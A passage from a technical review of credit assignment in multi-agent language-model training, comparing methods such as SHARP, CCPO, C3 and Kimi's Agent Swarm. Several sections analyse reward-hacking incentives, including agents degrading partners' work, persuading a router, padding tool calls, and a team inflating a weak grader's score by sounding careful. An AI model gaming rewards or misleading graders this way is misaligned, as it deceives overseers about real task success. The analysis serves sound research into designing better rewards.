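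Their own method, Dr. MAMR, removes the division and adds two terms to the advantage. The first is meant to reward a message for its influence on the next message, averaged over similar messages in other runs. The second rewards the reasoning agent for discarding its earlier work and starting again when this makes a correct final answer more likely. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks when they left out one change at a time.

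| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| ReMA | 41.0% |
| Dr. MAMR | 50.0% |
| With the division by turns kept | 45.0% |
| Without the influence term | 43.6% |
| Without the restart term | 47.2% |

All three changes seem to help, although two of the benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems. The influence term adds a new reward rather than dividing the system reward more accurately, and an agent can earn it by making its partner's writing worse.

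### What SHARP rewards

SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?*, also adds reward terms, but one of them measures each agent's effect on the final answer. A planner assigns subtasks to workers, which search the web or run code. All the agents are the same model with different prompts. Agent m receives the reward

$$R_m = 0.9\,G + 0.9\,C_m + 0.1\,T_m.$$

The first term is the shared reward, where G is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. $C_m$ is the agent's marginal credit. $T_m$ is the average validity of the agent's tool calls, or 0 if it makes none.

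To calculate a worker's marginal credit, the developer hides the worker's reply, lets the planner answer again, and subtracts the new score from the original one. This is removal credit, despite the word "Shapley" in SHARP's name, so two workers that find the same crucial fact each receive a credit of 0. The developer doesn't test removing the planner, whose marginal credit is a constant λ times the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero.

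Two published runs illustrate the calculation. In one, the team was asked what percentage of the world's Jews were Ashkenazi, the largest group, by 1931. A worker found the figure of 92%, and the team answered correctly. With the worker's reply hidden, the planner guessed 85%, so the worker's credit was 1. In the other, the team was asked which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker correctly reported that no formal parties existed yet. With that reply hidden, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican". This was evidently the expected answer, because the paper presents the worker as harmful, so the grader's mistake carried over into the removal credit.

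The combined reward doesn't add up to the system reward. Suppose a team answers correctly using one essential worker and one redundant one, λ is 1, and every tool call is valid and scores 1.

| Agent | Shared reward | Marginal credit | Tool use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.45 |
| Essential worker | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.90 |
| Redundant worker | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

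The three rewards total 4.35, while the system reward is 1. The rewards also have no effective cap, since the redundant worker receives 1.00 despite a removal credit of 0. Neither fact matters much for training, because SHARP uses GRPO, which rescales each agent's rewards.

Misalignment is a more serious problem. For a worker, the first two terms are aligned if hiding its reply also removes everything that depended on it. SHARP keeps the other agents' interactions, so this condition can fail. Suppose one worker finds a name and the planner asks another worker to look it up. If the first worker's reply is hidden, the name may still appear in the second worker's reply, and the first worker then gets no credit for finding it.

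The tool-use term can reward a worker for making the system worse. If the success rate falls by 5 percentage points, the worker loses 0.09 from the first two terms, but it gains 0.10 from the tool-use term if its tool calls go from all invalid to all valid. Its total reward can rise this way only if the success rate falls by no more than 5.6 points. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix sums over tool calls instead of averaging, so in that version a worker could earn more from 20 trivial calls than from a correct answer.

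Standardising the rewards can also cancel the effect of the tool-use term's small weight of 0.1. Suppose all eight runs in a group give the correct answer and a worker's marginal credit is always 0, but the worker makes one invalid tool call in one run. The worker's rewards then differ only in the tool-use term, and after standardisation that run has an advantage of −2.65 for the worker, the same as if it had been the only run with a wrong answer.

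The planner has the worst incentive, because it earns more when the team depends on its workers. If it writes down an answer from memory before asking a worker to check it, it will probably still answer correctly when the developer hides the worker's reply. With λ equal to 1, it then earns 0.90 from the first two terms. If it doesn't write the answer down and would fail without the reply, it earns 1.80. The second approach would earn more even if it lowered the team's success rate from 100% to 60%, because the average would still be 1.08. This example is based on the formula and doesn't describe how SHARP's planner actually behaved.

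### How much of SHARP's gain comes from credit

The main experiments used Qwen3-8B and four benchmarks. MuSiQue has questions that require several linked facts. GAIA-text has real-world questions for assistants with tools, WebWalkerQA tests finding information across web pages, and FRAMES tests retrieval and reasoning together. The researchers trained only on MuSiQue.

| Method | MuSiQue | GAIA-text | WebWalkerQA | FRAMES | Average |
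|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent with GRPO | 45.93 | 27.97 | 7.47 | 30.20 | 27.89 |
| MATPO | 47.00 | 31.65 | 7.47 | 37.10 | 30.81 |
| SHARP | 50.76 | 33.70 | 8.50 | 37.29 | 32.56 |

The paper reports average gains of 23.66% over single-agent methods and 14.05% over multi-agent methods. Both are relative gains over the average score of a set of baselines, and each set includes an untrained system. The best baseline, MATPO, trains a planner and workers on a shared reward. SHARP beats it by 1.75 points, a relative gain of 5.7%. On the three benchmarks SHARP didn't train on, its lead averages 1.1 points.

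The main results of *Who Deserves the Reward?* don't include M-GRPO, another hierarchical version of GRPO for teams, though it might also have been a useful comparison. The paper criticises both MATPO and M-GRPO for working at the level of whole runs, which makes it hard to separate the agents' contributions.

An ablation on MuSiQue provides better evidence about credit. Accuracy was 47.00% without marginal credit, 47.60% when only the planner received it, 48.00% when only the workers did, and 50.76% when all of them did. With 200 test questions, the partial gains are one or two questions each, and the full gain is seven or eight. The score without marginal credit is the same as MATPO's, so the researchers may have used MATPO as the baseline. If they did, the gains also include any effect of the tool-use term, which they don't report testing separately.

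Calculating the credit almost doubled the training time, from 684 to 1,345 seconds per batch. The additional runs only supplied scores, so SHARP didn't learn from more examples than the version without credit. But a developer could have used the extra time for larger groups or longer training with a shared reward, and the paper doesn't test either. The trained system may make up some of the extra time later, because it used about 8,300 tokens per question instead of 9,100.

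The share of worker calls with positive credit rose from 11.03% to 12.96%, while the share with negative credit fell from 5.48% to 4.40%. Even after training, hiding a worker's reply made no difference to the score in about 83% of calls. In those cases the marginal credit is zero, so the worker learns only from the other two terms.

### Removal credit for a thinker and a solver

CCPO, the main method of Li and colleagues, uses removal credit in a team of two. A Thinker writes reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. For each question, the team runs four times, and the Solver also answers four times alone. The Thinker's credit for a run is the team's score minus the score of one solo answer.

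Li and colleagues then normalise the credit separately for each role. They subtract a running average of the Thinker's credit, divide by its running standard deviation, and squeeze the result into the range from −1 to 1. Finally, they standardise it within each question, as GRPO does.

They prove that removal credit reduces noise if the solo score is closer to the ideal baseline than zero is. But zero is the wrong comparison with GRPO, because the shared-reward method has already subtracted the group's average, which accounts for the question's difficulty. The solo answers don't depend on what the Thinker wrote, so pairing each run with a different solo answer can only add noise.

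Suppose the team is right in all four runs, and the Solver alone is right in the first two and wrong in the last two. The Thinker's credits are 0, 0, 1 and 1. After standardisation, training discourages its first two messages and reinforces the last two, although all four led to correct answers and the pairing of team runs with solo runs was arbitrary. A shared reward would correctly leave the Thinker unchanged. SHARP avoids this problem because it recalculates the answer from the same run, with the same plan and the same replies from other workers, so its subtraction can remove some of the effect of luck in that run.

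The Solver can't have removal credit, because removing the Solver leaves no final answer. Its reward is instead a weighted average of the normalised team score and the normalised solo score. The weight on the team score rises when the Thinker has been helpful in the past. For example, if the Thinker's average credit is a tenth of the credit's standard deviation, the team score has a weight of 52% and the solo score 48%.

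This rewards the Solver for becoming like the self-reliant writer, whose solo score rose three times as much as the full system's score fell. If both scores vary by similar amounts, the Solver gains more reward from its higher solo score than it loses from the team's lower score, so its reward is not aligned with the system reward. A developer might still want a Solver that works even with a bad Thinker, but that goal differs from raising the system reward.

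Li and colleagues' second method, SEPO, doesn't need solo runs. A verifier gives the final answer +1 or −1, and each agent rates itself and its partner. These ratings determine an adjustment, weighted by 0.2, to each agent's share of the credit or blame. If the adjustments are measured relative to the group's average, they cancel out, so the two agents' rewards total twice the verifier's score, as they would with a shared reward. A correct answer always earns an agent more than a wrong one. But the division depends on the agents' ratings, and Li and colleagues offer no guarantee that these are accurate.

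They compared both methods with a shared reward on five mathematics benchmarks, using GRPO and GSPO, a related optimiser. The table shows how often each method had higher, equal or lower accuracy across every combination of model and benchmark with reported scores.

| Method and optimiser | Higher | Equal | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCPO with GRPO | 13 | 0 | 5 |
| CCPO with GSPO | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| SEPO with GSPO | 6 | 6 | 3 |

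With GRPO, CCPO improved all four models on MATH-500 by 1.0 to 2.2 points. Results on smaller benchmarks varied widely. On AMC23, which has 40 problems, CCPO raised one model's accuracy from 20% to 35% but lowered another's from 57.5% to 45%. With GSPO, one model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 87.0% to 84.4%.

Each result comes from a single training run, and Li and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences. They also say that the methods they compare didn't get the same amount of computation. They didn't test the Thinker's credit and the Solver's reward separately, so the improvements could come from the Solver's extra reward for working alone. When they removed the Thinker after training, accuracy fell by between 1.4 and 4.6 points, so the Thinker contributed something. But they didn't report the same test for teams trained on a shared reward, which would have shown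 whether CCPO reduced free-riding.

### Changing the credit without adding runs

*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) isolates the effect of credit much better. In its system, several agents answer the same question independently, a router picks one answer, and only that answer is graded. The paper compares different ways of turning the same grades into rewards, without generating anything extra.

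One rule gives the whole reward to the agent whose answer the router picked. The agents' rewards sum to the system's reward, and no agent receives more than the system earned. But an agent's reward isn't aligned with the system's when the agent can persuade the router. Suppose agent A is right 60% of the time, agent B is right 90% of the time, and the router picks each of them half the time. The system scores 0.75, and A earns 0.30. If A learns to write more convincingly and the router picks it 80% of the time, A earns 0.48 but the system scores only 0.66. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that the error in A's training signal is exactly the effect of the reward A takes from its competitors.

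Removal credit avoids this error by subtracting what the router would have earned without the agent. It has the same average gradient as the shared reward, so it can help only by reducing noise. Ben-Gal and Tong measured noise as the average squared size of an agent's update. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, exact removal credit reduced it to 0.37 times its value under the shared reward. But exact removal credit requires a grade for every answer, and in training only the picked answer has one.

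Their first practical estimate was much worse. To make up for missing grades, it gives more weight to answers that the router seldom picks, so an answer with a 1% chance of being picked may count a hundred times when it is picked. The estimate had 1.9 times the noise of the shared reward early in training and 15.4 times after training, when the router had become confident. Another version drops this weighting from the subtracted part and predicts an answer's grade from how many other answers give the same final number. That reduced the noise to 0.73 times that of the shared reward.

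A less noisy reward signal didn't help a team of three agents. Over seven repetitions, agents gained an average of 4.6 percentage points with the shared reward, 3.3 with the less noisy signal, and 3.4 with the noisier estimate. These differences could easily be due to chance.

Ben-Gal and Tong then trained teams of nine, in which every agent's reward depended on the luck of the other eight. The router picked answers at random, so every answer had the same chance of being picked, which made the first estimate reliable. Each team contained copies of one agent that answered the same questions but learned from different signals. In 24 of 30 comparisons, the copy with removal credit improved more than the copy with the shared reward. They had committed to this prediction before training any of the teams.

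A higher learning rate also did less harm with removal credit. Four of the ten copies trained with the shared reward became clearly worse than an untrained agent at twice the learning rate used for teams of three, but none trained with removal credit did. When each method used its own best learning rate, removal credit gained 5.5 points more than the shared reward (95% interval 0.1 to 20.0).

These results agree with the simulations by Deshmukh and colleagues, where separate credit improved learning in teams of ten but not in teams of two. The results show a benefit from credit alone, but the conditions were favourable because the nine agents didn't read one another's work. Rewarding only the picked agent did nearly as well, since the router picked at random and agents couldn't influence its choice.

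Standardising the updates, as GRPO does, is another obstacle to applying the result to SHARP and CCPO. When Ben-Gal and Tong did this, removal credit had 1.92 times the noise of the shared reward, instead of 0.73 times. Removal credit had made the differences between runs small, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarged them. A developer who wants less noise from removal credit may therefore have to skip standardisation.

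### Separate credit from a weak grader

All of these methods assume that the system reward is worth raising. *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor* (Park) tests what happens when the grader is weaker than the team. The paper is a student project for the Stanford course CS224R and has not been peer reviewed. It covers one pair of models and one kind of task.

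Three agents based on Llama-3.1-8B discussed a programming problem in a chat that their prompt described as private, then submitted code. A smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, read the chat and the code and gave a score between 0 and 1, without seeing the tests that determined whether the code worked. Park used GRPO with three credit rules. Under the first, every agent received the shared score. Under the second, the same grader graded each agent separately. Under the third, each agent received counterfactual credit, which compared the score with the one obtained after resampling that agent's contribution, as in COMA.

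Park repeated the training five times per rule and tested each team on 50 new problems. The last column shows how far the grader's score exceeded the true pass rate, with its standard error.

| Team and credit rule | True pass rate | Grader's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| Shared score | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| Grade for each agent | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |
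| Counterfactual credit | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |

Counterfactual credit nearly closed the gap. Park concludes that individual grades widen it, because each agent can copy whatever the grader scores highly. But the gap was just as wide with the shared score. Individual grades widened it only compared with a single agent, and that difference is close to the margin of error.

The grader was lenient, giving an average score of 0.61 to code that failed the tests and 0.73 to code that passed. In one case, it praised the team's discussion and peer review and gave 0.8 to code that failed every test, so a team could raise its score by sounding careful.

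The protective effect of counterfactual credit is harder to explain. In theory, this credit is aligned with the grader's score, not with the tests, and pushes agents in the same average direction as the shared score. The team with counterfactual credit ended with the lowest grader's score of the three teams, so it may simply have been less successful at raising that score. However, its true pass rate on the training problems rose by 13 percentage points, almost as much as the 15 points with the shared score.

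Park writes that each agent's credit multiplies the team's advantage. Taken literally, this means that an agent that made a below-average run even worse would have a negative credit and a negative advantage. Their product is positive, so training would reinforce the agent's harmful behavior. If the code works this way, the experiment didn't test ordinary counterfactual credit. The counterfactual rule also required three additional evaluations per run, and Park didn't give the other rules the same amount of computation.

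Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Park found little free-riding. Park tested for it by replacing one trained agent with the untrained model, and the grader's score hardly changed for any of the three-agent teams. But the score would also have hardly changed if the replaced agent had contributed nothing. To tell the two cases apart, Park would have had to remove the agent completely and run the tests on the code the other two produced.

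## Measurements of how accurate the assigned credit is

A team can improve in training even if its credit is inaccurate. Optimas's gains may come partly from its validation check and SHARP's partly from its tool-use reward, so neither result shows that the credit was right. A developer can test the credit more directly by changing one message in a run, letting the rest of the team continue from there, and measuring how much the system reward changes. Teams of language models suit this test because most of what one agent passes to another is text, which is possible to save and restore.

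### Replaying a run from a recorded point

In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) calculate credit from such replays. Their method, C3, treats a run as a series of decision points. At each point, one agent reads its input and writes a whole message. The trace is the record of everything written so far.

To assess a plan in the question-answering system, the developer resets the system to the point just before the planner wrote it and samples several alternative plans from the same planner. The retriever and the writer then finish the run from each plan. Their responses vary at random, so each plan gets several continuations. If $\hat Q_j$ is the average reward over plan j's continuations, and each of the n plans has equally many, the plan's credit is

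$$\hat A_j = \hat Q_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \ne j} \hat Q_k.$$

Here is an invented example with four plans and four continuations each.

| Plan | Correct answers | Average reward | Average of the other plans | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.42 | +0.33 |
| B | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| D | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.58 | −0.33 |

C3 leaves a plan's own result out of the average that the plan is compared with, because a good result would otherwise raise that average and reduce the plan's credit. COMA makes the same comparison between an agent's action and its usual behaviour, but it relies on a critic's predictions, while C3 runs the alternatives.

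With unlimited continuations, the credits within a single run would also add up, though only to the actual reward minus the reward expected at the start, because the expectations in between cancel out. Suppose the team averages 0.60 on a question. A good plan raises the expected reward to 0.75, a poor search lowers it to 0.50, and the writer then gets the answer right, for a reward of 1. The planner's credit is +0.15, the retriever's −0.25 and the writer's +0.50. These sum to 0.40, which equals 1 − 0.60.

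C3 compares each message with its module's usual behaviour, so every module's credit averages zero over its own messages. C3 can therefore help a developer choose between two plans, but not decide whether the planner contributes more than the retriever.

### When a replay is exact

A replay gives the right answer on average only if the trace records everything that affects what follows. Chen and colleagues require that, for any message the developer might insert, restarting from the trace gives later messages and rewards the same probabilities as restarting from the system's complete state. The later messages may differ from those in the original run, since those differences are part of the effect the developer wants to measure.

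Chen and colleagues distinguish three cases. In a recorded system, the trace contains every relevant input, including tool results, memory contents and decisions about which agent acts next, and the developer restores all of it. In a resampled system, some component is random, and the developer draws it again with the right probabilities. This makes the credit noisier but doesn't bias it. In a system with hidden state, something the developer neither restores nor resamples affects the rest of the run. For example, a tool may have changed a database, and resetting the conversation doesn't change it back. C3 offers no guarantee for systems with hidden state, and Chen and colleagues advise developers to assume hidden state unless they can show otherwise.

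The teams in their own experiments solve mathematics problems and meet the condition by design, because a program builds each agent's prompt from the question, earlier messages and fixed templates, all of which are in the trace.

Hidden state can make even the sign of a module's credit impossible to determine from logs. Zhang proves this in the survey of credit assignment with an example that is easy to adapt to a retriever. Suppose the retriever can use index A or index B, and a hidden setting is on half the time. The retriever uses A whenever the setting is on and B whenever it is off, and every logged run succeeds. In one possible system, A would always work, but B would fail with the setting on, so A's success rate would be 50 percentage points higher than B's. In another, B would always work, but A would fail with the setting off, so B's rate would be higher by the same amount. Both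 systems produce identical logs, so collecting more of them wouldn't show which index is better.

Zhang also distinguishes three operations that developers might all call a replay: feeding the saved text back into a model, resuming the model's exact internal state, and restoring the outside environment from a checkpoint. Even the first can introduce small differences from the original run. Zhang recommends repeating nominally identical branches to measure how much their results vary, because a credit smaller than that variation means little.

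### Replayed credit against a trained critic

Chen and colleagues compared C3 with a critic that predicts each message's value. They used a team of two modules, a Reasoner that writes a plan and an Actor that writes the graded solution. Both modules used Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. The researchers held its weights fixed so that the results would reflect the assigned credit rather than the effects of training.

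The critic learned from 400 decision points, with four alternative messages at each and four continuations of each message. The researchers then tested both methods on 100 new decision points, where they ran another 16 continuations of each message as a reference. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

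| Credit estimate | Rank correlation with the reference |
|---|---|
| Trained critic | 0.29 |
| C3, 4 continuations | 0.69 |
| Another set of 16 continuations | 0.73 |

These averages leave out decision points where an estimate gave all four messages the same value, so the last row covers 88 points and the others 79. On the 75 points that allowed every comparison, C3 scored 0.70 and the second set of 16 continuations scored 0.76, so four continuations were nearly as informative about the messages' order as 16. The score of 0.73 also shows that 16 continuations often don't determine the order. An estimate without noise should agree with the reference better than another noisy one does, so 0.73 isn't an upper limit.

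The reference uses the same kind of replay as C3, so agreement between the two shows that C3 isn't too noisy, but doesn't rule out a faulty reset. If a replay failed to restore a database, both would contain the same error. This is a minor concern for the mathematics team, whose prompts are fully recorded, but a serious one for agents that use tools that change.

Learned credit may be more accurate than the critic's low score suggests. The critic was a small text encoder trained on only 1,600 messages. Retraining it on up to four times as many runs didn't close the gap, but Chen and colleagues didn't try a much larger model. On other tasks, Optimas's learned rewards ordered about 78% of output pairs correctly. A trained critic also needs no further runs, whereas C3 needed 16 at each decision point.

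### How many replays a credit estimate needs

The noise in C3's credit depends on how many runs the developer spends at a decision point. If a message's reward has variance σ² over repeated continuations, and the developer divides $B_u$ runs equally among n alternatives, the variance of each credit is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat A_j) = \frac{\sigma^2 n^2}{B_u\,(n-1)}.$$

Suppose each continuation succeeds half the time, so σ² is 0.25. With four plans and 16 runs in total, the variance of a plan's credit is 0.25 × 16/(16 × 3) = 0.083, and the standard deviation is 0.29. Plan A's credit of +0.33 in the example is only slightly larger than this standard deviation. Halving the standard deviation to 0.14 takes 64 runs. Using only two plans would reduce the standard deviation to 0.25 with 16 runs, but the developer would learn about fewer plans.

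The formula contains no term for the number of agents. Chen and colleagues checked it on six workflows with 2 to 10 decision points, and the observed variance was between 0.90 and 1.07 times the prediction. Longer workflows still need more runs, because the runs are divided among more decision points. For example, eight runs spread evenly over five decision points leave fewer than two alternatives at each, so C3 has nothing to compare.

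Low noise is useful only if it is small relative to the differences in value between the alternatives. To test this, Chen and colleagues divided each message's four continuations into two pairs and calculated credits from each pair separately. The split-half reliability is the rank correlation between the two sets of credits. In the table, signal is the variance of the messages' true values, and noise is the variance of an average over four continuations.

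| Workflow | Decision points | Signal | Noise | Split-half reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agent chain | 2 | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.64 |
| Three-agent chain | 3 | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.16 |
| Two agents, two turns each | 4 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.46 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 4 | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.28 |
| Five-agent chain | 5 | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.15 |
| Ten-agent chain | 10 | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.01 |

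In the ten-agent chain, the two sets of credits are practically unrelated. Noise roughly doubles between the first row and the last, which explains some of the decline, but the signal becomes about 25 times smaller. All these measurements concern the first agent in each workflow. In the ten-agent chain, that agent only restates the problem, and the nine agents after it may correct a poor restatement. Most of its messages are therefore about equally good, so ranking them has little value.

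The workflow in which two agents take two turns each is much more reliable than the three-agent chain, although it has more decision points, so length alone doesn't determine reliability. What later agents can repair may matter more, as it did in the mathematics pipelines of Bu and colleagues.

Chen and colleagues' model of these results also gives the cost of better credit. If S is the signal and the variance of a single continuation is σ², two independent averages over h continuations should have a correlation of

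$$\frac{S}{S + \sigma^2/h}.$$

For the ten-agent chain, σ² is 4 × 0.049 = 0.196, so reaching a correlation of 0.5 would take about 65 continuations of each message (0.196/0.003), each running through nine more agents. With four alternative messages, assessing one agent on one problem would take about 260 runs.

The published reliabilities also exclude decision points where either pair of continuations gave every message the same credit, often because the team always solved the problem or never did. Between 163 and 346 of the 500 decision points per workflow remained. At the others, the replays produced no ranking for the developer to check.

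### What deleting an agent measures

Removal credit and Shapley values need scores for teams with a module missing. When agents exchange text, an empty message usually replaces the missing module's output, as in CCPO, where the Solver answers without the Thinker's reasoning. Chen and colleagues prove that the empty message adds an offset to the credit by changing what later agents read.

Suppose the writer's prompt quotes the plan word for word, and the planner writes an empty plan with probability p. The writer then receives a non-empty plan with probability 1 − p in normal runs, and never after the deletion. The total variation distance between the distributions of the writer's inputs in these two cases is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any set of inputs, so it is at least 1 − p. A trained planner almost never writes an empty plan, so the distance is close to its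 maximum of 1.

The effect on the reward depends on how the writer reacts. If V(o) is the expected reward when the writer reads input o, the offset is

$$B = \mathbb{E}_P[V(o)] - \mathbb{E}_Q[V(o)], \qquad |B| \le (\max V - \min V)\,\mathrm{TV}(P, Q).$$

The number of runs doesn't appear in the formula, so more runs give a more precise estimate of the two averages but don't bring them closer together. The offset can still be zero, for example if the writer ignores the plan.

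The offset doesn't change how one agent's messages rank by credit. Suppose the planner is equally likely to write three plans, which lead to average rewards of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40. Compared with the planner's usual average of 0.60, the plans have credits of +0.20, 0 and −0.20. If an empty plan leads to 0.50, their removal credits are 0.30, 0.10 and −0.10. Each is 0.10 higher because the developer subtracts 0.50 instead of 0.60 from all three rewards.

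For a planner that acts first, the offset also has no effect on GRPO, which subtracts the average credit of runs on the same question. But the retriever reads a new plan in every run, and each plan can produce its own offset, so subtracting one average doesn't remove them all.

Offsets are a larger problem when a developer compares modules. In the running example, the retriever's removal credit is 0.50 and the planner's is 0.30. Suppose the writer never saw an empty passage list in training and refuses to answer when it gets one, even when it could answer correctly without passages. If these refusals lower the reward by 0.25, then half of the retriever's credit comes from the writer's reaction to an unfamiliar prompt. With a writer that handled empty lists sensibly, the retriever's credit would be 0.25, less than the planner's.

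Shapley values are more exposed to this problem because they also use scores for smaller teams. In a three-module system, seven of the eight coalition scores contain at least one default. Sampling more orders of joining reduces the noise in a Shapley value but does not remove the offsets. Shapley values can also rank one module's alternatives in the wrong order, as when the self-reliant writer received a higher value than the better original.

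Whether the offset is an error depends on what the developer wants to know. C3 measures whether a message was better than the agent's usual ones, and for that purpose the offset is a bias. Removal credit measures what the current team would lose without the agent, and the writer's poor handling of the removal is a real part of that loss. But a developer who plans to remove the retriever permanently would probably adapt the writer first, and should measure the loss afterward.

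Chen and colleagues also estimated the offset at 150 decision points of a three-agent team by deleting the Reasoner's plan. The offset's average absolute size was 0.20 at the 52 points where the later agents' answers depended strongly on the plan and some plans scored better than others, and 0.135 at the other 98. Replacing the plan with a placeholder message instead of deleting it made no detectable difference.

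Some of this apparent offset is probably noise. The average absolute offset would be above zero even if every true offset were zero, because chance differences in either direction count as positive. For example, if a team succeeds half the time with or without the plan, the success rates in two sets of 16 runs will differ by about 0.14 on average. With signs included, the average offset at the 52 points was +0.02, so deleting the plan helped nearly as much as it hurt. The proof that an offset can arise doesn't depend on these measurements, but the offset's typical size remains uncertain.

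### Naming the cause of a failure

After a failed run, a developer may only want to know which agent made the decisive mistake and at which step. Benchmarks such as Who&When test whether a model can identify both from the log. This task differs from estimating credit because it covers only failures and involves identifying one mistake instead of assigning a value to every message.

A developer can replay a run to check whether a model has correctly identified the step that caused a failure. If the model identifies the search at step 4, the developer can replace that search several times and see how often the run then succeeds. The test may also show that more than one step could be blamed. For example, a run that failed after a bad search might have succeeded if any one of the plan, the search or the writer's message had been better.

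### Training on replayed credit

Chen and colleagues also trained the two-agent team with C3 and compared it with MAPPO and MAGRPO. Each method had eight graded runs per problem. In C3, these were two plans with four solutions each, while in the other methods they were all separate. With messages limited to 512 tokens, C3 reached 82.8% on MATH-500, compared with 74.5% for MAGRPO and 69.3% for MAPPO. Its lead over MAGRPO was 8.28 points across five training runs (95% interval 7.48 to 9.08). On three other mathematics benchmarks, its lead over MAGRPO could have been due to chance.

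The gain was much smaller when messages could be up to 2,048 tokens long. The table shows the accuracy of one trained team per method. MAGRPO's training later became unstable, and its final team solved only 1.9% of MATH-500, so the table uses a version saved before that happened.

| Team | MATH-500 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.5% | 75.8% |
| MAPPO | 88.9% | 78.3% |
| MAGRPO, before the instability | 89.0% | 76.9% |
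| C3 | 89.5% | 81.1% |

Under the longer token limit, C3 leads MAGRPO on MATH-500 by 0.5 points. C3's 82.8% under the 512-token limit is below the untrained team's score under the longer limit. Much of the larger gain under the 512-token limit may therefore come from learning to finish within it, rather than from solving harder problems. The difference on AMC23 is more encouraging, but that benchmark is small, and each method had one training run.

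The methods also differ in ways other than how they assign credit. For example, MAPPO divides each message's advantage by the message's length, and C3 doesn't. C3 also uses fewer tokens, because its eight solutions share two plans and the team writes 10 messages per problem instead of 16. With the longer limit, C3 used 120.0 million tokens in training, compared with 191.9 million for MAPPO and 213.6 million for MAGRPO.

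### How developers reward deployed teams

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), from the Chinese AI company Moonshot, gives the most detailed public account of a deployed team of agents. In its Agent Swarm system, an orchestrator model splits a task into parts, creates subagents and runs them in parallel. Kimi's website lists a maximum of 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps. The training avoids dividing credit among the agents because only the orchestrator learns. The subagents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator treats their replies as information from its environment.

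Moonshot says it freezes the subagents to avoid unstable training and ambiguous credit. Only the orchestrator learns, so there is no reward to divide. It still has to learn which of its many decisions helped, but that is credit assignment over time. The drawback is that the subagents don't learn from the team's results.

The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}.$$

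The first part of the reward is for creating subagents, because the orchestrator otherwise tends to settle into doing everything itself. That reward alone would encourage it to create subagents with nothing useful to do, so the second part, $r_{\text{finish}}$, rewards completed subtasks. The last part, $r_{\text{perf}}$, scores the result of the whole task.

These two bonuses aren't aligned with the task result. An orchestrator could earn both by assigning many easy subtasks that add nothing to the answer, much like a planner with a bonus for every sub-question that finds a match. Moonshot therefore gradually reduces $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training. After that, the orchestrator's reward depends only on the task result, so the two are aligned as long as the subagents stay the same. But Moonshot starts with small subagents to save computation and later switches to larger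 ones, so the orchestrator has to adjust to the new subagents during training.

Moonshot also limits the time a run may take, which it measures in critical steps. For each stage, it adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest subagent:

$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_t \Big(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\Big).$$

If the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents that need 5, 8 and 20 steps, the stage counts as 21 critical steps, although the team takes 34 in total. Splitting the longest subtask into two parts of 10 steps reduces the count to 11. Under this limit, adding subagents for trivial tasks saves no time because it doesn't reduce the count.

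The swarm had an F1 score of 79.0% on searches that required many separate items, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and finished up to 4.5 times as fast. F1 combines the share of required items the system found with the share of its answers that were correct. These results are evidence for using a team, but they don't show how frozen subagents compare with subagents that learn. Moonshot has since introduced a larger model in *Kimi K3* (2026).

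C3 could in principle check the orchestrator's decisions, but replaying such a team would take a lot of computation. Checking a decision near the start of a 1,500-step run may require repeating most of those steps for every continuation, and the websites that the subagents visit may have changed. Ordinary logs can't replace these replays because, as Zhang points out in the survey of orchestration traces, when an orchestrator creates a subagent, the log doesn't record how the same run would have gone without it.

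In a review of research and company documents up to May 2026, Zhang found only one industrial system, Kimi, whose developer had described training the orchestrator with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's material on Codex and Anthropic's on Claude Code describe agents that work in parallel, but not whether either company trains them to coordinate. These public accounts of the three systems report no tests of whether module rewards add up, stay aligned with the system reward or stay within a cap.
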